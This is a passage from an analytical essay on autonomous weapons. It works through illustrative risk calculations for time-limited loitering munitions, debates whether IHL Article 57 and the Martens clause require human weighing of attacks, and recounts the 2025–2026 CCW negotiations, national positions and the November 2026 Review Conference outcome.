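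**Graded control.** Amoroso and Tamburrini's default for every weapon is that a person chooses the targets, as on the top two of Sharkey's levels, so the commander could not turn to other work. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, a person might only supervise a system that shoots down incoming missiles, or only approve the targets a machine selects in a desert with no civilians. A weapon's ability to loiter is a reason for more human control. Someone would therefore have to choose each tank on the farmland, and would have a good chance of noticing the crew's raised hands.

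The obvious military objection is that an enemy could make the munitions useless by jamming the radio link. Agreement on exceptions could also take years, during which the default would forbid uses that nearly everyone accepts. But the model leaves some room for judgement in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow a weapon to attack without further human involvement if the limits on time and space were so tight that its choices could reliably be traced to a person. Their example is several missiles that are fired at a specific line of tanks and divide the tanks among themselves. An afternoon over farmland involves more time and space than that, so the commander needs some way to tell how tight the limits must be.

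### Half an hour or six hours

Suppose that 20 civilian vehicles cross the farmland every hour, and the munitions wrongly match 0.5 per cent of them to a tank. For simplicity, assume that every match leads to a strike, that there are enough munitions for every strike, and that one mistake does not make another more likely.

| Time switched on | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrongful matches | Chance of at least one |
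|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 hours | 40 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 6 hours | 120 | 0.6 | 45% |

The last column is calculated from the chance that every vehicle crosses safely. For ten vehicles, that chance is 0.995 to the power of 10, or about 95 per cent. For 120 vehicles, it is about 55 per cent.

A commander who judged at noon that a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle was acceptable has therefore not judged a six-hour mission acceptable. Dividing the six hours into twelve half-hour permissions does not help if she renews each one without looking, because the total risk is still 45 per cent. Short permissions are useful if she checks the road before renewing them and is willing to stop.

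She can also change the area by leaving out the gravel road. If only four civilian vehicles an hour use the farm tracks in the rest of the area, the expected number of wrongful matches over six hours is 0.12, and the chance of at least one is 11 per cent. However, the tanks may use the road, where the weapon would not attack them.

A stricter definition of the target has a similar effect. Wood suggests requiring several sensors to agree, for example radar, sound and ground vibrations. If that reduced wrongful matches to 0.05 per cent, six hours on the original area would carry a risk of about 6 per cent. But tanks on soft ground cause few vibrations, as Wood notes, so operators might have to switch that sensor off after rain. The commander would then need to recalculate the risk using the remaining sensors' error rate.

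Limiting the number of strikes reduces the total harm but doesn't make any single strike better judged. Suppose that each hour, on average, the munitions correctly identify 0.9 tanks and mistake 0.1 civilian vehicles for tanks. Without a limit, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle in six hours is about 45 per cent. If she allows only one strike, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but she also gives up most of the tanks. In both cases, the munitions hit about nine tanks for every civilian vehicle. The limit gives least protection when her intelligence about the enemy is wrong, because if the tanks never come, there is still a 45 per cent chance that the one strike she allowed will hit a civilian vehicle.

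All these figures depend on conditions staying roughly the same. Suppose the munitions mistake only combine harvesters for targets, and harvesters make up one in 200 vehicles over the year. In harvest week, one vehicle in ten may be a harvester. The expected number of wrongful matches in half an hour would then be one, and the chance of at least one would rise from 5 per cent to 65. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control on knowledge of the weapon combined with awareness of what else is in the target area. She needs both, because the 0.5 per cent comes from the test report, but only someone who knows the district can tell her when the harvest is.

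Traffic can change faster than harvests. If shelling in a nearby town sends 200 vehicles an hour down the road, a half-hour permission has a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful match. If a soldier watching the road can recall the munitions within two minutes of the increase, about seven vehicles would cross in that time, and the risk would fall to roughly 3 per cent. The commander's earlier judgement then has to hold only until the soldier notices a problem, which is much easier than predicting the whole afternoon. If the enemy jams the link, the commander has to predict the whole afternoon again, so the munitions should stop attacking when they lose contact.

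The error rate also leaves out civilians near a real tank. If each civilian vehicle takes three minutes to drive the three kilometres of road, there is one on the road at any time on average. A strike on a tank there would endanger vehicles up to 60 metres away in either direction, or 4 per cent of the road's length, so about one strike in 25 would endanger a civilian vehicle. The commander can weigh that risk against the value of a tank at noon, though opponents of advance judgement tend not to admit it. She would find it harder to estimate whether the tank will still be worth destroying at four, when the enemy may have turned back or agreed to a ceasefire.

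Whether a 5 per cent risk is acceptable is a separate question. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who think autonomous weapons violate the rule of distinction misunderstand it. A small chance of a mistake need not break that rule; if it did, armies could hardly use any weapon. But the duty to take feasible precautions still applies. If the tanks will probably arrive between 2:00 and 2:30, a commander who leaves the munitions on for six hours adds 40 percentage points of risk for very little military gain.

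### A ship, a field and a town

How well an advance judgement lasts depends on which facts the strike turns on, and how quickly they change.

| | Ship's missile defence | Loitering munition over open ground | Search for individuals in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weapon matches | A fast object heading for the ship | The shape, sound or radar signal of military equipment | A face, a weapon or a way of moving |
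| What else the decision depends on | Whether friendly or civilian aircraft are about | Who is nearby, and whether the crew have surrendered | Whether he is a fighter, is wounded or is surrendering, and who is with him |
| How quickly that can change | Usually slowly enough for the crew to follow | Over hours, sometimes minutes | Within seconds |

Few harmless things on the open sea look like an incoming missile, so the captain can decide in advance to shoot down anything that does. A person who checked each target would almost never decide differently. The captain's decision no longer holds when the ship enters a port near an airport, or when friendly aircraft are returning. The British Tornado was returning when a Patriot battery shot it down. A captain can avoid much of the risk of shooting down harmless aircraft by choosing when to switch the automatic mode on and off, provided she keeps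 track of what is flying nearby.

Permissions can be shorter on open ground. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Few civilian objects give off the signal of an air defence radar, so mistaken identity may be rare. But the enemy can move a radar from an empty hill to a street beside a school, where it gives off the same signal, so better radar recognition would not protect the children. The operator can shorten the search, keep it well away from towns, or have somebody check the site before the munition dives.

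At least one air force has found that limiting the area a weapon searches is not enough in a war among civilians. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally only search for its own targets, within a box the operator had drawn. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification to let a person pick out the target with a laser.

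A weapon that searches a town for individual fighters would need to be extraordinarily accurate for a time limit to keep the risk to civilians low and still leave enough time for the search. If 2,000 civilians an hour pass its sensors and it wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of them, it makes ten wrongful matches an hour. To keep the chance of a wrongful match at about 5 per cent, the commander would have to switch it off after 18 seconds. For a half-hour search at the same risk, the weapon would have to wrongly match no more than one civilian in 20,000.

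Even a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would not be good enough, because a fighter may have dropped his rifle, be bleeding in a doorway, or be carrying his daughter across the street. A decision about the town as a whole cannot take these facts into account, because they concern one man at one moment. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), which discusses attackers who do not specify the time and place at which they will use force, argues for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. The case for such a ban is very strong in a town and weaker in a trench from which every civilian has fled, although soldiers in trenches also get wounded and surrender.

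In a town, the target best suited to advance judgement is a named enemy general. His status stays the same even though his cars and uniform may change, so the commander's staff can spend weeks establishing that he is a lawful target and how much civilian harm his death would justify. Most of the weighing is already done when a drone finds him at a café table. Someone still has to check whether the people with him are his bodyguards or his children, and be able to call off the strike.

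## Does international law require that a human do the weighing?

Software that recognises children or a person watching the drone's video could check the general's café table. Many people would want a person to do it. Lawyers disagree about whether IHL requires that, and in 2026 governments argued for weeks in Geneva over how to word an answer.

### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

In Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the duties to verify targets, choose means that spare civilians and refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some lawyers read this as a requirement of human judgement:

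1. These duties fall on the people who plan or decide upon an attack.
2. Nobody can fulfil them without judging whether the target is lawful and whether the harm would be excessive.
3. A machine cannot have legal duties, so it cannot fulfil them on anyone's behalf.
4. A person must therefore make these judgements for every attack.

Hardly anyone disputes that machines have no legal duties. In December 2025, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". This wording is in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the experts kept revising. A machine may still be able to do the work that a person's duty requires. A restaurant owner with a legal duty to keep meat below 5°C can fulfil it by using a thermostat. Similarly, a commander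 can use radar to verify a target. If software identifies tanks better than her staff do, her duty to do everything feasible to verify targets may oblige her to use it.

The duty to refrain from disproportionate attacks is harder to hand over to software, because it concerns the decision itself. Suppose software estimates the harm, compares it with the military advantage and launches a munition. If the commander who switched it on decided upon that attack, she should have had some expectation of the harm and judged it acceptable. If she did not decide upon it, nobody did, and this part of Article 57 applies to nobody. The drafters seem to have assumed that this could not happen.

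Other lawyers read the Protocol as requiring a result but not a particular way of reaching it. Several of its rules mention no individual. The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies whoever or whatever carries them out, and Article 48 binds the parties to the conflict, which are states and armed groups rather than officers. Defenders of this reading can also appeal to the treaty's purpose of protecting civilians, since insisting on soldiers seems to defeat that purpose if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians.

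Under the reasonable commander standard, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker could expect, whatever the result. One reading is that the law requires a sound process, which a machine could carry out. A court could then ask what a reasonable person with the software's data would have expected, without assuming that the software expected anything.

The careful version works for estimating harm, but less well for judging whether the harm is excessive, because somebody has to give the software a limit on harm. Whoever chose that limit made the moral judgement, perhaps years earlier and about drone workshops in general. A commander who chose it this morning for this operation is plausibly one of the people who decided upon this attack, but a programmer who chose it in peacetime hardly is.

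The text therefore best supports a requirement between the two readings. For each attack, at least one person must know enough to form an expectation of the civilian harm, and must judge that it would not be excessive. Machines may do the surveillance and the calculations, and Article 57 does not require a person to see every target. How demanding the requirement is depends on how much fighting counts as one attack, which nobody has settled.

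The clause on cancellation is less clear. Attackers must call off an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected, but the drafters did not say to whom. An army that avoided this duty by having nobody watch the target would not be taking constant care. It therefore needs either a person or a sensor that can notice that the target is protected, but the text does not specify which.

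Some critics rely instead on what machines can't do. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) points out that some assessments in combat depend on tone of voice, facial expressions, body language and local culture. It argues that people can understand behaviour nobody foresaw because they can identify with other human beings, whereas programmers must prepare a machine in advance. The point about programmers fits Arkin's ethical governor better than models that learn from examples. A legal requirement based on machines' limitations would also lapse if machines overcame them, while the argument from the word "decide" would still hold.

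### The Martens clause

Critics of autonomous weapons can also appeal to a clause that Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments could not agree on the status of civilians who resist an occupying army. Under the modern form of the Martens clause, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers are still protected by principles that come from custom, from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience. Additional Protocol I, the CCW's preamble and the experts' draft of December 2025 all contain versions of the clause.

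Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. The most cautious treat it as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties have gaps. Others use it to choose the more humane of two possible readings of a treaty. The boldest think it can make a weapon unlawful even if no treaty or custom bans it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic relied on the clause in a 2018 report, arguing that no existing treaty specifically covers fully autonomous weapons and that such weapons offend humanity and public conscience.

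The boldest reading of the Martens Clause, that it can ban a weapon by itself, has little support in practice. An essay on the site of the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, calls the clause "International Law's Favourite Rule That Nobody Uses". In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. If the clause could not settle the question of nuclear weapons, it probably doesn't ban a munition that finds and attacks tanks on its own.

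The clause is more promising as a guide to interpreting Article 57, which has at least two possible readings. But people who disagree about the machines will also disagree about which reading is more humane. Someone who thinks death by machine offends human dignity will choose the reading that requires a person, while a family that would be safer if a machine chose the targets may well prefer the reading that does not.

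Opinion surveys seem to offer a way to measure the public conscience. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries about fully autonomous weapons, on behalf of campaigners against them. It found that 61 per cent opposed using such weapons and 21 per cent supported it. About two thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, which is some evidence that people are not only afraid of malfunctions.

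People's answers to surveys about autonomous weapons depend a good deal on what they know. In an American survey experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found more support for these weapons when they would protect American troops or when other countries were developing them. If an extra fact changes somebody's view, the first answer may have been a reaction to the phrase "killer robot" rather than a considered judgement. A better survey would have separate questions about attacking tanks on farmland and fighters in a town, and would give the expected deaths with and without a person approving each target. It would also include people who live where armies might use the weapons. The Ipsos survey covered Russia, Israel and the United States, but not Ukraine, Sudan or Yemen.

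Even a perfect survey of public opinion could not settle the law. If 70 per cent of people in a country at war approved of bombing the enemy's homes, no serious lawyer would conclude that public conscience permitted it. Majority opposition to a weapon is therefore not enough to make it unlawful. It is evidence that there may be a moral reason against the weapon, but somebody still has to examine that reason.

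### From "human-machine interaction" to "control and human judgement"

The CCW's member states have tried for years to define the human role. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Article 36 (2019) noted that only principle (c) was new that year. It calls for "human-machine interaction" that ensures compliance with the law, and the amount of interaction may vary with the weapon and the situation.

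The vagueness was deliberate. The United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to any mention of human control, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. By September 2026, France and Britain were ready to accept a text that included the word "control".

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group of experts from 2024 to 2026 and wrote the rolling text. A version from November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version had no such prohibition, but described this judgement and control as "needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law. In den Bosch had also moved the idea from the part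 that restates existing law to the part specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

These changes made the text easier to accept because people who think the law requires human judgement can read "needed" as a legal necessity, while those who think it requires only a certain result can read it as a fact about present machines.

The December draft then said that states should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command, which included "assessment of legal obligations by a human" and "due regard for ethical considerations". The human was to assess, in particular, the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander could make that assessment at noon for the whole afternoon, so the phrase did not require anyone to judge each target. The draft also did not specify who should consider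 the ethics. Even so, these phrases came closest to a statement that a person must do the weighing and that it involves more than law.

On 1 September 2026, during the experts' final week, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch welcomed a paragraph that would ensure that a human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations. In her statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control". Delegates instead settled on "control and human judgement", in which "human" grammatically applies only to "judgement". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

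The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records that on 3 September the chair sent the paragraphs on the human role to informal talks. The next day he proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegates could keep negotiating. The report is therefore officially dated 4 September, although the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th.

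Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and that the final version omits the reference to ethical considerations.

It is less certain whether the final report kept the human assessment of legal obligations. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the losses. On 3 September the chair said he had split one of the measures in two, apparently the one on the chain of command, and had kept the second half because many delegations thought it essential. In the December draft, that half contained the human assessment. Hours before adoption, Türkiye still referred to the measure on mission parameters as 36(d), the fourth item. It had been third in December, which suggests that the extra measure was still there. The phrase, or something close to it, is probably in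 the official report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. But negotiations continued after Türkiye spoke, and the transcripts are not official records, so quoting the phrase as agreed would require checking that document first.

The adopted report also doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. This omission may matter more than the order of "control" and "human", because a commander can't judge what harm to expect from a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict. The chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report still requires that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

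Another change limits which weapons the report covers. Before adoption, the chair put on record that delegates took a "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. Missiles that divide up a line of tanks which officers have already picked out would therefore apparently fall outside the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Munitions that choose among whatever tanks cross the farmland would fall inside it. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a person who only describes the targets leaves the choice of what to attack to the weapon.

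According to another essay on the Lieber Institute's site, the report does little more than restate existing law. If so, the report can't settle whether a human must do the weighing, because people disagree about what existing law requires.

### Why governments disagree

| | View of the human role | New binding rules? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | People must keep control, and no autonomous weapon should target people | Yes |
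| Human Rights Watch | Meaningful human control, and no autonomous weapon should target people | Yes |
| Austria | People must always remain in control | Yes |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the mission | No |
| Russia | Human control matters, but each state should choose its form | No |
| Türkiye | Existing law is the only standard, and control need not be constant or direct | No |
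| China | Welcomes the consensus report | Open to new rules, if all parties agree |

None of these governments claims that machines may do all the weighing. The American position rests on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Lieber Institute essay *Human Responsibility Retained* (May 2026) describes the directive as the foundation of American policy and mentions no later revision. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

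American delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions. They also say that a fixed standard would handicap armies whose enemies ignore it, and that commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons remain accountable anyway.

The claim that existing law already demands human judgement about proportionality implies that a person must do some of the weighing, so the United States and its critics disagree mainly about how much. A ship's missile defence does need less attention than a munition over a city, but "appropriate" has no minimum, so an army could decide that 20 seconds per target is appropriate. "Good faith" requires only honesty, so Asaro's button-presser may satisfy it without knowing much about the target. The essay illustrates the policy with an operator on a destroyer who authorises an attack on a suspicious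 vessel, an easy case that doesn't show what would be appropriate if nobody approved the target.

The worry that enemies will ignore the law is a reason not to accept limits unilaterally, but it is a weaker objection to a treaty that binds both sides and that both obey.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could help to reduce harm. It called human control important, but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. Austria wants common rules because many national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria has the better argument, because a Russian officer and a Ukrainian one could each comply with their own state's version of human control, and neither government would have an agreed standard by which to criticise the other.

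Türkiye gave the most detailed explanation of what it thought it was agreeing to. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it insisted that "must" in the report only reflects obligations a state already has. It did not accept that the phrase "control and human judgement" creates a new standard or requires constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also didn't want the report to become a step towards a treaty, or to limit legitimate research and industry. Türkiye is right that Article 57 doesn't require constant direct control, but a rule could be much stricter than "existing law, as each state understands it" without requiring that.

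In September, China welcomed the report and supported further rules within the CCW, but said little else. In a 2022 working paper, it had called weapons unacceptable only if they were lethal, worked without any human intervention, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and evolved beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

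The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing international humanitarian law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists.

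For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can change status, and the ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Under this rule, no autonomous weapon could attack the drone workshop or the lorry that supplies it, because both are military objectives only by use. The rule is much easier to apply than "appropriate judgement", and it leaves humans to weigh the cases where the facts change fastest. But it would also prevent an army without a working radio link from sending an autonomous weapon after an ordinary lorry full of ammunition.

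Treaty supporters who say IHL already requires a person to do the weighing have to explain why new rules are needed. They can answer that states often write down what the law already requires so that others can't deny it, as they did in 1977 with the principle of distinction. But the ICRC openly asks for more than existing law contains, so its proposals are weak evidence of what the law requires now.

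### "Any lawful use"

The legal question also arose in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, the Pentagon resisted additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on access to Anthropic's technology for "any lawful use". OpenAI, a rival developer, then reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

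A contract that permits "any lawful use" of Claude restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does. If international humanitarian law requires a person to judge every attack, the contract already rules out letting Claude do it alone. If the law requires only a sound process, the contract allows it once someone persuades the Pentagon's lawyers that the process is sound. A clause that refers to existing policy is a firmer limit today, but the department can rewrite its own directive. The clause would protect against that only if the contract fixed the version in force when the parties signed.

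A ban on fully autonomous weapons would also not cover much of what software does in an attack. Claude reportedly ranks targets in Maven, but a person makes the final decision, so the ban would not cover that use, no matter how little the person checks the ranking.

One can reasonably object that a company should not decide how a democracy fights. Voters can't remove the company's directors, and if one supplier refuses a contract, a less careful one may take it. But a developer may know better than its customer how unreliable a model is, and the customer should learn this before a war.

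### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a small majority. Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting the negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a mandate to finish the negotiations within a year.

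In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes an ICRC statement that describes the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

The conference began on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries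 agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

The experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The experts have to produce a text, which goes further than another round of discussion, but the states that object to a binding one have not yet had to give anything up.

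The conference was closer to world opinion than the vote of 163 suggests. A state can vote for "an instrument" in New York without wanting a binding one, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't oblige anyone to negotiate. The figure of around 100 is a better measure of support for a treaty. In Geneva, any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement, however many states support it. Consensus means any treaty would have the support of the states most likely to use the weapons, but it also lets those states veto rules that would inconvenience them.

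Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither. A treaty on the human role would also be harder to enforce than those treaties, because inspectors can count mines in a warehouse but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software needs a person's approval to attack. An army could also change that overnight with an update.
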